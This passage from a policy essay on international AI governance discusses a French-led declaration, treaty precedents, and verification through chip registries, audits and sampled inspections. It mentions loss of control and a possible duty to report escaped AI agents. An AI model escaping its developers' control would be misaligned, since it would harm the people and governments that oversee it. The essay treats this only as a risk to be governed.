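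The declaration is more specific than the White House Accord in some ways. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models, and that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. But the French government's announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's contents, but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

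Weak international texts have sometimes led to strong ones. The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, but the conference that adopted it also called for talks on a protocol, with a target of signing it in 1987, which governments met. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, came 68 years after the Geneva Protocol. The ozone negotiators had a date for the next agreement, a new scientific discovery and companies with a reason to settle. The French-led declaration has no such date, though new AI incidents could create some of the pressure for a stronger agreement.

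The declaration can replace a treaty only if one was otherwise available. In the United States, the president must agree to submit a treaty to the Senate, where it normally needs the support of 67 senators. Trump opposes international regulation, so the declaration probably displaces little that the United States would have accepted. It may displace more in countries whose leaders had joined the September call to consider an international body that would help check compliance. If those leaders now regard a public repository as sufficient, the declaration will have weakened their original demand.

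Declarations have become easier for companies and some governments to sign. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign a much broader declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although 61 countries, including China, signed it. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in Macron's meeting and planned to make AI a priority of the British G20 presidency in 2027. But different coalitions are pursuing different aims. The United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed a separate declaration in San Francisco, also in November 2026. The National describes it as a commitment to protect sensitive AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains, which is closer to competition policy than to limits on dangerous development.

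Governments could produce something more exact at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Under Belfield's 2024 plan, national safety institutes would first test frontier models and develop their network, and governments would then use summits to agree on common safeguards. After that, an international agency would begin to monitor compliance and try out data centre inspections. Governments in Geneva could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and what a model assessment must contain. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has said that countries may take different approaches to monitoring models. That flexibility could help more of them sign, but it would make their results harder to compare.

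### Using company and national checks to verify a treaty

An AI treaty could use existing checks, following the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Developers would keep records of their chips, training runs and incidents, national regulators would collect and test those records, and international inspectors would check a sample. Developers' own auditors might do much of the routine work. This would be cheaper than creating a separate inspectorate to examine everything, and many of the staff would already understand the technology.

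Existing company audits would need to change before a foreign government could rely on them. Anthropic, for example, chooses its own reviewers. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an assurance from reviewers who were chosen by an American company and had examined only its procedures. The American and Chinese governments could instead approve a list of auditors together, agree on the questions and let each side see some of the underlying evidence.

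Protecting confidential information will be difficult. VOA reports that Triolo thinks the lasting value of an incident channel depends on how it protects sensitive information. Chemical companies accepted inspectors partly because managed access let them hide information irrelevant to the inspection, but an AI developer's weights and training methods may be worth far more than a process for making ink. Belfield's random challenges to chips help because they reveal only whether the chips are busy. He also proposes giving advanced chips unique identification numbers and listing them in a registry, then recording who holds them and conducting random audits. The US could use the same records to enforce its export controls, and they could support a later treaty, although China may distrust a system designed to restrict its supply of chips.

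National reports are useless if the government that sends them is cheating. Suppose international inspectors visit 10 of a country's 50 declared data centres at random. If the country hides an illegal training run at one of these sites, the inspectors have a 20 percent chance of visiting it. If the run needs four sites, their chance of visiting at least one is about 60 percent. If the run takes place at an undeclared site, they have no chance of finding it unless intelligence, missing chips or a whistleblower leads them there.

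The checks a treaty needs depend on what it requires. Governments could verify a promise to report escaped AI agents largely through company logs and national regulators, because victims in other countries would often notice an incident and could complain if it went unreported. A ban on large training runs would need inspectors with access to data centres and a way to search for hidden ones. National rules could provide a chip registry, trained staff and the legal right to enter a company's buildings, but each government would still need its own evidence that no other party was running a secret project.
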